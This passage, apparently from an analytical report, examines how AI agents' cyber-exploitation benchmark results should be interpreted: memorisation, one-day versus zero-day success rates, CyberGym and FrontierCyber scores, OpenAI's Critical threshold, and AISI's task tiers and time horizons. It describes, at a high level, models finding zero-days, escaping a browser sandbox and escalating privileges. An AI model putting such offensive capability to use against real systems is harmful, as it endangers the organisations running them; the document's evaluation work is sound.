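| FORGE | CVE entry and linked material | Triggered fault in a generated application | 409 of 603 flaws |
| ReproBench | CVE number | Working environment and proof of concept on real firmware | 8 of 150 flaw and model pairs |
| SEC-bench Pro | Vulnerable program | Proof of concept | 85.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
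| ExploitBench | Description, patch, source code, running target | Partial credit up to code execution | Code execution on 18 of 41 flaws (Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitGym | Description, triggering input, source code, running target | Code execution through the intended flaw | 157 of 898 flaws (Mythos Preview) |
| OpenAI's set of recent V8 flaws | Presumably as in ExploitBench | Code execution | 39.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

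The Cisco test can't be placed on this scale because nobody ran the drafts. CVE-Bench, the web vulnerability benchmark with the faulty checks, falls mostly in the limited exploit category.

The rates in the table can't be used to rank the systems because the tasks differ. ReproBench has the lowest rate, but its agents must do work that is already done for them in ExploitGym, which requires a much stronger attack. Even CVE-GENIE and FORGE, the two rows that share CVEs, involve different targets.

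### Memorisation

A public flaw may also have a public exploit, and a model may have been trained on it. The model could then reproduce the attack without being able to work it out. A remembered exploit is just as dangerous to an unpatched server as a new one. But memorisation matters when people use a success rate to predict how an agent will handle future CVEs, because nobody has published exploits for those yet.

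Recall can also be partial. A model might remember a complete exploit, only the cause of a flaw, or only a general technique that works on many similar flaws. Human specialists also learn techniques from published exploits, and a model that applies one to a new flaw shows skill. Lee and Brumley report mostly recall of general techniques. In the runs that reliably produced primitives, the agents read the patch, worked out what had gone wrong and built on that.

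ExploitBench tries to prevent simple copying by running each submission three times, each with a different memory layout, and giving credit only if all three runs succeed. An audit found 429 submissions in the main runs that relied on a fixed memory address, and none earned credit for it. This check protects well against an address copied from an old write-up, but less well against a complete memorised exploit that finds the right addresses as it runs. Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

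One of Mythos Preview's attacks is evidence against it. The attack used a route that Lee had once discussed privately with the person who wrote the original exploit for that flaw. The two had dismissed the route as too complex, and Lee knew of no public information about the technique, so the model apparently came up with it independently. This one case can't show how many of the model's other 17 successes were equally original.

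The most common safeguard against memorisation is to test a model on vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ends. Eleven of the 15 vulnerabilities in the 2024 experiment were disclosed after GPT-4's cut-off, and the agent exploited nine of them, or 82%. It exploited all four of the older ones. The sample is too small for that difference to show whether memorisation helped.

The cut-off was a weaker safeguard in that experiment than it seems, because the agent could search the web and could have found a write-up of a new flaw as easily as a person could. A date cut-off only prevents the model from remembering an exploit, so testers also have to stop the agent from looking one up.

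Useful information about a flaw may also appear before the date of its CVE. Maintainers of open-source software often publish a fix before the CVE entry, and the fix can reveal a great deal about the flaw. Wang and colleagues recovered triggering inputs for many V8 flaws from the tests that developers had published with the patches. If a model was trained between the fix and the entry, its training data could include such a test, even though the official dates would make the flaw look new.

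Testers also need the cut-off date for the exact version of the model. A developer can change a model without changing its name, as happened with the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and further training could include newer material.

These tests are small because recent flaws are scarce. OpenAI used 20, and Cheng and colleagues used 12 attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. All 12 became public after the training cut-offs of the models tested. Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on all 12, with eight attempts allowed at each. That result is hard to explain by memorisation, but it covers only one kind of software, and the agents had to find the flaws as well as exploit them. Such sets also go out of date, so OpenAI's 20 flaws will not guard against memorisation in a model whose training data extends into 2027.

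GPT-6 Astra may have scored lower on the recent flaws because it had not memorised exploits for them or because they are harder, and splitting the flaws by training cut-off can't separate these explanations. Testing an older model whose training ended before anyone disclosed the flaws in either set would help. That model could not have memorised exploits from either set, so if it also did much worse on the recent flaws, they are probably harder. It might not achieve code execution on either set, but ExploitBench's partial credit would still show how far it got.

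## Why results on one-day and zero-day vulnerabilities differ

In a one-day test, the agent knows which flaw to attack. In a search for zero-days, it has to find a flaw before it can exploit one, so it can fail at either stage. For a given set of flaws:

P(success) = P(find) × P(exploit, given found)

An agent that finds 40% of the flaws in a test set and exploits half of those it finds will succeed on 20% of the set. If the testers point out every flaw, its success rate would rise to 50%, provided the flaws it missed were as easy to exploit as the ones it found. The rate would probably be somewhat lower, because flaws that are easy to find tend to be easy to exploit too.

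### GPT-4 without the CVE descriptions

Fang and colleagues repeated their 2024 experiment on the same 15 vulnerabilities without the CVE descriptions. GPT-4's success rate fell from 87% (13 vulnerabilities) to 7% (one). It still identified the correct vulnerability in five of the 15 cases (33.3%). All three rates count a case if GPT-4 succeeded in at least one of five runs.

Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified five of the flaws but exploited only one of them. It should have exploited about four if the descriptions had helped it only to find flaws. With the descriptions, it failed on only two vulnerabilities in the whole set, so it must have exploited at least three of these five. GPT-4 could therefore identify at least two flaws without help that it exploited only when it had the description.

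Agents probably succeed more often on one-day vulnerabilities than on zero-days because they are given a description, which often identifies the faulty part of the software and what an attack requires, such as an ordinary user account. Without one, an agent may correctly guess that a website mishandles database queries but fail to find which of its hundred pages does so. The description also confirms that the flaw exists, which gives the agent a reason to continue after a failed attempt.

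GPT-4's behaviour fits this explanation. Without a description of the vulnerability, it could list several types of attack that might work, but it typically chose one and tried variations of it without going back to the others. It also took slightly fewer actions without the description (21.3 on average, compared with 24.3), although the task was much harder. Fang and colleagues suspect that the limit on how much text the model could process at once was part of the cause, and suggest that helper agents or a separate planning component might help.

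Counting the best of five runs may also explain the difference. GPT-4 knew the flaw in all five runs when it had the description, but without it may have identified the flaw in only one run, which left one chance to exploit it. Its success rate in single runs with the description was 40%. At that rate, one run at each of five known flaws would produce two successes on average, and one or none about a third of the time. The result of one in five is therefore weak evidence that descriptions help with exploitation itself, although they very likely do.

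The researchers also report that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ended. There were 11 of these, and no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%. The researchers may have counted only the nine that GPT-4 had exploited when given the description, since five out of nine is 55.6%. In that case, all five vulnerabilities that GPT-4 identified were too new for it to have memorised.

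### CVE-Bench

Fifteen vulnerabilities are too few to say how much a description usually helps. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 critical vulnerabilities in open-source web applications, with and without the public description. An agent succeeded if it achieved any of eight effects, such as reading protected data or signing in as the administrator.

The paper is inconsistent about its main result. The introduction gives a best score of 13% with the description, and Shaikh cites it that way, but the results section gives 13% without the description and 25% with it. It is therefore unclear whether the description doubled the best score from five of the 40 vulnerabilities to ten. Some of the successes may also be false, because the benchmark's original checks had the faults described earlier.

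AutoGPT, one of the three agents tested, did better without the description. The researchers read its logs and found that it had exploited easier flaws than the ones in the CVE entries. These attacks counted as successes because the benchmark accepted any of the eight effects. A description can therefore lower an agent's score by directing it to a difficult flaw when an easier one is available. Without descriptions, CVE-Bench measures whether an agent can break into an application known to be vulnerable. This is closer to an attacker's aim than finding one particular flaw, but the formula above no longer applies, since an agent can succeed without finding the listed flaw.

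Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, published newer scores for four models on a later version of CVE-Bench. The table shows the results with a simple scaffold:

| Model | No description, one attempt | No description, 16 attempts | Description, one attempt | Description, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 18.3% | 20.0% | 26.1% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.0% | 15.0% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
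| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.4% | 17.5% | 15.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 27.5% |

With one attempt, the models averaged 14.9% without the description and 18.9% with it. With 16 attempts, the averages were 16.9% and 30.6%. The difference grew from four percentage points to almost 14 because the extra attempts added about 12 points when the agents had the description and only two when they didn't.

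Extra attempts probably help an agent more when it has a description of the vulnerability, because it works on the right flaw every time and one attempt may succeed by luck. Without a description, the agent probably looks in the same obvious places each time and keeps finding the same few flaws. The measured gap between one-day and zero-day results therefore depends on the number of attempts. Comparing the best of 16 attempts with a description against a single attempt without one would overstate the gap.

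### CyberGym's four levels of information

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) varied the information given to agents in smaller steps and across a much larger set of vulnerabilities. The benchmark has 1,507 memory flaws from 188 open-source projects, all found by a Google service that feeds programs large numbers of random inputs. An agent succeeds if it produces a proof of concept, an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched version. CyberGym therefore tests whether agents can locate and trigger flaws, but not whether they can carry out the rest of an exploit.

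| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The source code of the vulnerable program |
| 1 | The source code and a short description of the flaw |
| 2 | All of the above and a crash record, which shows where the program failed |
| 3 | All of the above, the patch and the patched source code |

GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, so the description raised its success rate by a factor of 2.7. It did much better still at levels 2 and 3. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, the description raised the success rate by a factor of 13. The two factors are hard to compare because GPT-4.1 had so few successes even with the description, and because agents only have to cause a crash in CyberGym.

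Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the level 0 result. The agent succeeded at level 0 on five of the 142 flaws disclosed after GPT-4.1's training data ended, or 3.5%, the same rate as for the whole set. At level 1, it succeeded on eight of the 142. The description seems to have helped less with these newer flaws than with the whole set, but the counts are so small that the difference could easily be chance.

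CyberGym's level 0 score understates how often an agent finds a flaw. The agent may look for any flaw, but it usually gets credit only for the one the patch fixes. If it finds a different flaw that is still in the patched version, its input crashes both versions and counts as a failure, though an attacker might be just as interested in that flaw. The scores are also low because agents have trouble finding and triggering flaws. In *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 920 flaws, agents have to find a flaw, trigger it and then patch it. They had a high success rate at writing patches, but the first two steps remained difficult and lowered their overall results.

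Researchers disagree about which level represents a one-day attack. Wang, Shi and colleagues choose level 3, because real attackers study patches to work out what was wrong with the old version. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) treats level 1 as the most realistic, because a developer handling a bug report has the code and a description but not the solution. It argues that the higher levels give away parts of the answer. The right choice depends on whether the test is meant to represent an attacker's work or a developer's. Two "one-day success rates" from the same benchmark could differ greatly if one came from level 1 and the other from level 3.

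Liu and colleagues used a similar design for web applications in AgentCyberRange. Their agents receive the application's address alone, the address and a list of the vulnerable pages, or the address, the list and the type of flaw on each page. Comparing results across the three conditions would show how much of a description's value comes from the location and how much from the type of flaw.

### CyberGym scores in 2026

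The best score in the 2025 paper was GPT-5's 22.0% on a subset of 300 flaws at level 1. Open-weight models have since scored much higher. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports full-benchmark scores of 82.9% for Kimi K3, 80.6% for GLM-5.3 and 70.7% for DeepSeek-V4 Flash, presumably also at level 1, the benchmark's standard setting.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked whether such scores measure the reproduction of known flaws. In their level 1 run, GLM-5.3 passed 1,286 of the 1,507 tasks, or 85.3%. They then checked whether the input in each pass had triggered the intended flaw. In 89 cases it had triggered a different one, and in 10 the evidence was insufficient. Without these 99 passes, the score is 78.8%. In one case, GLM-5.3 triggered an unrelated flaw elsewhere in a font-processing library and passed only because the patched version also fixed that flaw.

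Ding and Wu also found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks, for example a description that pointed to the wrong flaw or a patch that left part of the flaw in place. GLM-5.3 passed 90% of the consistent tasks and 69% of the inconsistent ones. About one in five of its passes on the inconsistent tasks had triggered a flaw other than the intended one, compared with 3.7% on the consistent tasks. Agents that rely heavily on descriptions would be expected to produce these results, although a faulty patch can also cause the benchmark to reject a correct input. A language model made many of the judgments about which flaw an input had triggered, and Ding and Wu say these judgments need independent validation.

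The 2026 scores show that agents have become much better at triggering a flaw that somebody has described. Measuring how much they still depend on the description would require level 0 scores for the same models. Even if the next models improve equally at working with and without a description, most of the gain will appear at level 0, and the gap will narrow partly because level 1 scores above 80% have little room to rise.

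### Why zero-day searches usually produce counts

These benchmarks contain only known, reproducible flaws, even when the agent gets no description of them, so each failure means the agent missed a flaw that was there. In a real search for zero-days, an agent that finds nothing may have missed flaws, or the program may have had none that the agent could have found.

Finding a zero-day also means searching much more code. The median program in CyberGym has 387,491 lines of code, and the median patch changes seven lines in one file. An agent that has the patch can start from those seven lines, while an agent looking for a zero-day has to decide which parts of the program are worth reading and has no signal for when to stop.

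Testers can check whether each flaw an agent reports is real and calculate what share of its reports were correct. But nobody knows how many flaws exist, so testers can't tell what share of them the agent found, and results of real searches are usually counts of flaws or costs per flaw.

Wang, Shi and colleagues ran such a search with two models on the current versions of 431 open-source projects. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes and GPT-5 caused 56. After removing duplicates and investigating the causes by hand, the researchers confirmed seven zero-days from GPT-4.1 and 22 from GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore found about five flaws per hundred projects, which isn't a 5% success rate because one project can contain several flaws and another none.

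The overlap between the two models' findings gives a rough estimate of the missing denominator, the number of flaws that such agents could find. GPT-5 found four of the seven flaws that GPT-4.1 found, or 57%. If it also found 57% of all such flaws, there were about 39. This estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the two searches were independent. Both models probably found the easiest flaws, which would make 39 too low. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither model could ever find.

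Agents also find zero-days by accident. During the main CyberGym tests, 759 inputs crashed patched programs, so they had not simply reproduced the known flaw. Only 35 of them still crashed the latest versions, and those crashes were caused by nine separate zero-days, which had been in the software for an average of 969 days. The number of crashes can therefore be many times higher than the number of new flaws.

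Cost per flaw includes the money spent on failed runs. In the 2024 experiment, a run with the description cost $3.52 on average, so five runs at each of the 15 vulnerabilities cost about $264, or roughly $20 for each of the 13 that GPT-4 exploited. The runs without descriptions took a similar number of actions, so they probably cost about the same, which would put the cost of their single success at about $264. These figures are useful for comparing methods on the same software, but they can change suddenly when a search moves to better-tested software, because searches that find nothing still add to the cost.

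A test can measure a success rate on zero-days if its designers prepare a fixed set of new flaws. Shaikh describes one such test, ZeroDayBench, which uses 22 novel vulnerabilities. Even the best models found and patched only a fraction of them. The agents had to patch the flaws rather than exploit them, so the result isn't directly comparable to a one-day exploit rate.

### FrontierCyber

Irregular uses goals instead of flaws as the denominator of its success rate. Each of the 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber suite gives the agent a security goal on real, current software or hardware, and a checker can verify whether the agent reached it. The designers don't plant a flaw or prepare a route to the goal. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges (38%), and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15%).

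| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

This is one of the few zero-day tests with a stated number of failures, and both models faced the same version of it. But the 38% isn't a zero-day success rate, because some challenges can be solved by exploiting a known vulnerability in a realistic configuration, and Irregular doesn't give separate results for solutions that required a new flaw. Some of the unsolved challenges may be impossible. The difficulty levels are only predictions, and both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium.

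Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One was in a widely used database system, and the attack also worked on the latest release at the time. Another was in a component of a common browser. The testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would need another flaw to take over a browser with normal settings. A third let an app on an up-to-date mobile device change text messages that it only had permission to read.

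### OpenAI's tests on hardened targets and its Critical threshold

OpenAI reported stronger results from expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. The browser attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer, and the operating system attack took the model from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

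These tests contributed to OpenAI's decision about the model's risk level. The company's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for dangerous capabilities, has a level called Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
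- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached it, and two days later it released the model with its most advanced cyber capabilities restricted. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, which is one level lower.

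The threshold for a Critical rating doesn't include a success rate. It requires exploits in "many" systems but doesn't specify how many, out of how many attempts or at what cost. This makes sense for a policy about safeguards, because a model that can do enormous damage on one attempt in fifty needs them too. But readers can't work out from the rating how often GPT-6 Astra would succeed against a given target.

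OpenAI's public evidence also doesn't show how much the experts contributed. They led the tests, but the first condition requires a model to work without human intervention. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, uses the looser phrase "without a person guiding each step". If an expert chose a promising part of the browser, or told the model to continue after a failure, the test would fit the looser phrase but might not meet the first condition. OpenAI may have met that condition in tests that it didn't describe in detail.

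Irregular concluded that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's conclusion. The two may have used different targets or different definitions of "hardened", and OpenAI's experts may have given the model more time or help. Neither gives enough detail to tell. The disagreement suggests that success against well-protected systems still depends heavily on the test conditions.

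### Who has confirmed the findings

| Search | Who ran it | Result | Outside confirmation at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, 2025 | University researchers | 34 zero-days, including those found by accident | Maintainers had patched 10, and 4 had CVE entries |
| FrontierCyber, 2026 | Irregular, working with OpenAI | 86 of 226 goals, some possibly through known flaws | Irregular was disclosing the flaws to the companies and maintainers concerned |
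| Hardened browser and operating system, 2026 | OpenAI, with experts | Working attacks on both, number of attempts not stated | None reported |

Outside evidence best supports the university researchers' zero-day results, although those came from much weaker models. The GPT-6 Astra findings are more impressive but harder to check. Irregular's results are more independent than OpenAI's own because it is a separate company, but it tested the model in cooperation with OpenAI. Both companies withheld technical details, as they should while attackers might still be able to exploit the flaws. Patches and CVE entries would later let outsiders confirm that the flaws were real, but not find out how many attempts failed.

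### Whether the gap is closing

There is good evidence that agents have improved at zero-day work. In 2024, GPT-4 could exploit only one of 15 flaws when it was given no description of them. GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as the previous model, and nobody told it which flaw to use. It also found two zero-days in V8 during a test meant to cover known flaws. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, it found a route that nobody had planted, though such a route need not involve a new software flaw.

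Sceptics can object that most of this evidence consists of selected successes. A company that describes three zero-days may have needed ten attempts or ten thousand, and the descriptions would look the same. Companies also have little reason to write case studies about unsuccessful searches. This objection is strong against the expert-led tests, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts, but much weaker against FrontierCyber, because Irregular reports the 140 challenges that GPT-6 Astra did not solve.

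Selected successes still support some conclusions. A single zero-day in a widely used database system can put thousands of organisations at risk, and an attacker can use the same exploit against many of them. It may matter more to defenders that an agent can find such flaws affordably than that it fails in most attempts. But estimating how likely an agent is to break into one particular product requires data on the failures too.

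Zero-day success rates can also rise without agents getting better at finding flaws, if they get better at exploiting the ones they find. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 identified five of the 15 flaws and exploited one. If it had exploited those five as reliably as it exploited flaws that were described to it, its success rate would have risen from 7% to 29%, even though it found no more of them. GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor at exploiting known flaws, which alone could explain some of its gains on FrontierCyber.

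The published results therefore support the claim that agents can now find and exploit some zero-days in real products, and do so more often than before. They don't show how much the gap between one-day and zero-day success rates has narrowed, because the clearest comparisons on the same flaws used weaker models, and the strongest model's results don't include a matching one-day test. OpenAI could provide one by running GPT-6 Astra on its 20 recent V8 flaws with and without the descriptions and patches, allowing the same number of attempts each way. If it also recorded how often the model located the right flaw, outsiders could tell whether finding or exploiting flaws was now harder.

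## How task difficulty changes the rate

If an agent solves 90% of the tasks in one test and 20% in another, the first test may just have had easier tasks. Readers can correct for this only if they know how hard the tasks were, and difficulty has no agreed unit. Testers usually grade it by how much experience or time a person would need, how many steps depend on one another, or how strong the defences are.

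### What each grade captures and misses

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them, which reflects the specialised knowledge each task requires. But a model is trained on far more text than a specialist could read, so it may easily solve a task that would take a person ten years' experience. It may still fail at a task that a beginner could solve through patient exploration.

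Human solving time, as a measure of difficulty, gives a number instead of a category, but eight hours of routine searching count the same as eight hours spent on one difficult idea. The number also depends on which people the testers time. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) took its human times from a hacking competition, and its estimate of the agents' ability changed with the share of top teams it counted as experts.

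A count of dependent steps reflects how small failure rates add up over a long attack, but it treats all steps as equally hard. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* lists seven steps for Cooling Tower and 32 for The Last Ones. Yet models solved The Last Ones first, and the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished it twice as often as Cooling Tower. The count also depends on where designers choose to end one step and begin the next.

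The strength of the defences matters most for predicting whether attacks on well-protected companies will succeed, but nobody has a scale for measuring it. A defence makes a task harder only if it blocks a route the agent would take. AISI expected Zero Energy's defences to hold throughout 2026, but they did not.

All four grades rest on human judgements of difficulty, which can be wrong for a model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved more of the challenges that Irregular had labelled Hard than of those labelled Medium. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by grading each task on its median success rate across all the models tested, with a lower median meaning a harder task. The grade then reflects how models perform, but it changes when the testers add a model, and nobody can grade a new task before testing models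 on it. Tasks that are slightly out of reach also get the same grade as impossible ones.

### AISI's four tiers

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four tiers. The table shows the number of tasks in each tier of a 70-task subset, which AISI published in July 2026. It also shows Mythos Preview's scores from April, as given in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. These scores may come from a different selection of tasks.

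| Tier | Experience a person would need | Tasks in the subset | Mythos Preview's score | Token budget per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 | about 95% | 2.5 million |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 | about 85% | 2.5 million |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 | about 93% | 50 million |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 | 73% | 50 million |

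According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in late 2023 solved fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks, and by late 2025 the best models solved about half. No model solved an expert task before April 2025. The boundaries between tiers are not fixed, however. The report describes apprentice tasks as needing less than one year of experience, while AISI's later definition is one to three years.

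Mythos Preview appears to do better on practitioner tasks than on apprentice tasks, most likely because it had 20 times as many tokens for each practitioner task. AISI put the lower two tiers on one chart and the upper two on another, each with its own token budget, so readers can compare scores only within a chart.

The Decoder reported a few weeks later that every current frontier model had been fully solving AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026. That conflicts with the 85% score on apprentice tasks in April, unless the report refers to a larger budget or a different set of tasks.

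### Two expert scores for one model

AISI's April evaluation reports a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert tasks, but its evaluation of GPT-5.5, published shortly afterwards, reports 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The lower figure covers the expert tier of what Digital Watch calls AISI's advanced suite, which is part of a collection of 95 tasks. AISI built the advanced tasks with two security companies, Irregular and Crystal Peak Security. AISI describes the tasks behind the 73% figure only as the expert level of its capture-the-flag suite and doesn't list them.

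The later expert tier probably had 21 tasks. Four models scored 71.4%, 68.6%, 52.4% and 48.6% on it. If each model attempted every task five times, 21 is the only number of tasks below 37 that would produce all four scores, from 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes in 105 attempts.

If the 73% came from those 21 tasks, it would mean 77 successes, five more than the 72 behind the 68.6%. It could also have come from the eight expert tasks in the 70-task subset, where it would mean 29 successes in 40 attempts. AISI may have changed the tasks between the two evaluations, corrected a check or run the model again. The gap is too small to suggest that the model got worse. GPT-5.5's 71.4% should be compared with the 68.6% from the same evaluation, not with the 73%.

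### Time horizons

There are only four tiers, so a model can improve a great deal without reaching the next one. A time horizon puts difficulty on a continuous scale. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

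Testers first give each task a human solving time, then run the model on all the tasks. They fit a curve in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of human time rises, and read the horizon off the curve. The usual form is the logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(H/t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, H is the 50% horizon, and s is the slope, or how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

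If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the curve gives it a 65% chance on a 30-minute task, 35% on a two-hour task and 14% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31, the number of times 60 minutes must be halved to reach the 80% horizon.

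The same model therefore has a horizon of 60 minutes if it has to succeed 50% of the time, and 12 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. With a steeper slope of 1.2, the 50% horizon would still be 60 minutes but the 80% horizon would be 27 minutes. The steeper the slope, the more sharply the time a task takes a human separates the tasks the model can do from those it can't. If the model's chance of success didn't vary with that time, the slope would be zero and the model would have no horizon.

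A horizon of 60 minutes refers to tasks that take a person 60 minutes, and the agent may finish them much sooner. The horizon applies only to tasks like those in the test. For example, AISI reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's narrow cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task.

### How fast the horizons have grown

An early cyber study, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five benchmarks and found that the 50% horizon was doubling about every five months. The best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes. Peters, who did the study, lists its limits in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025). Each model had one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates, and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions.

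At about the same time, AISI estimated the 50% horizon at over an hour, at least ten times as long as the other estimate. The two estimates used different tasks and may also have judged human speed differently. Competition records often list the time of the first team to solve a puzzle, which is shorter than a typical expert would need. If testers underestimate every human time by a factor of ten, every horizon will be ten times too short, but the doubling time will be unaffected. Studies can therefore agree on how fast horizons are growing even when they disagree on how long they are.

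The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a third estimate, from Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts. Lyptus put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at roughly three hours, with a budget of two million tokens.

| Estimate | Success rate used | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
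| Peters | 50% | Five years up to mid-2025 | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 2023 to 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | From 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | From 2024 | 5.7 months |

A doubling time of 8 months multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. AISI's later estimate starts in late 2024, when models trained to reason at length before answering appeared, so it leaves out the slower years before. AISI had also described the 8 months as an upper bound. For both reasons, the difference between the estimates doesn't mean that progress suddenly sped up between November and February.

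METR found a similar effect in its software tests. The horizon it measured doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, but about every three months when the researchers used only models from 2024. They warned that this difference made extrapolation unreliable.

AISI checked whether its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months depended on any one model. Leaving out models one at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate is fairly stable for that period and set of tasks. This check doesn't cover errors in how long the tasks take humans. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

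### Why the method broke down in 2026

Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the 4.7-month trend predicted, but AISI couldn't say by how much because its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth in every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

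Fitting a logistic curve requires failures on long tasks to show where success falls off. If a model never fails on 12-hour tasks, its results are compatible with a horizon of 20 hours or 200, and the upper error bound becomes very large. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how models perform without writing out their reasoning, likewise treats a logistic fit as inappropriate for any benchmark on which a model scores 100%.

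AISI kept the horizon measurable by limiting tokens and using a simple scaffold, both of which cause more failures. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The measured horizon can still be used to compare models under the same limit, but it underestimates what the newest ones can do.

In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the best 80% horizon at roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. These estimates came from a modified curve-fitting method that discourages extreme results. Fourteen hours is longer than any task AISI had reported in May, so that figure is an extrapolation unless AISI had since added longer tasks. In May, AISI had said it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a single jump or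 the start of a faster trend. Its list of posts up to late October 2026 shows no later post devoted to cyber doubling times.

### Saturation and the mix of tasks

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so further improvement barely changes their scores. AISI's lower tiers saturated first. By spring 2026, the practitioner tier was also close to saturation, with GPT-5.5 at 99% and Mythos Preview at about 93%. Expert-tier scores still separated the stronger models from the weaker ones, with Claude Opus 4.7 at only 48.6%. But GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview differed there by about three attempts in 105, which is too few to rank them.

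A single average across all the tiers would have hidden most of the remaining differences. Eight of the 70 tasks in AISI's subset are expert tasks, so going from solving none of them to solving all of them would raise a model's overall score by only 11 percentage points.

The average also depends on how many tasks the testers include at each difficulty level. An agent that solved all non-expert tasks, 80% of apprentice tasks, 50% of practitioner tasks and 10% of expert tasks would score 69% on the 70-task subset. If the task counts were reversed across the four levels, with 8 non-expert tasks and 18 expert ones, the same agent would score 54%.

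Irregular's narrow challenges show the same effect with different skills. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose from 85% to 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, and from 51% to 52% in evasion. A suite made up mostly of vulnerability tasks would therefore show much more improvement than one made up mostly of evasion tasks. The next model can't score higher than GPT-6 Astra in the first two categories, however much better it is.

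McFadyen and colleagues found that, on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, newer models improved most on the harder ones, partly because older models already solved many of the easy ones. A test made up mostly of easy tasks will therefore understate progress, so testers have to keep adding harder tasks to measure it.

Changing the tasks makes it harder to compare new results with old ones. For its July comparison of open and closed models, AISI therefore used the 70-task subset, which older models had also attempted. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 in all four tiers, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI then repeated the comparison on its full suite of 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens, and each open model still matched the same closed model, so the result is less likely to have depended on the choice of tasks.

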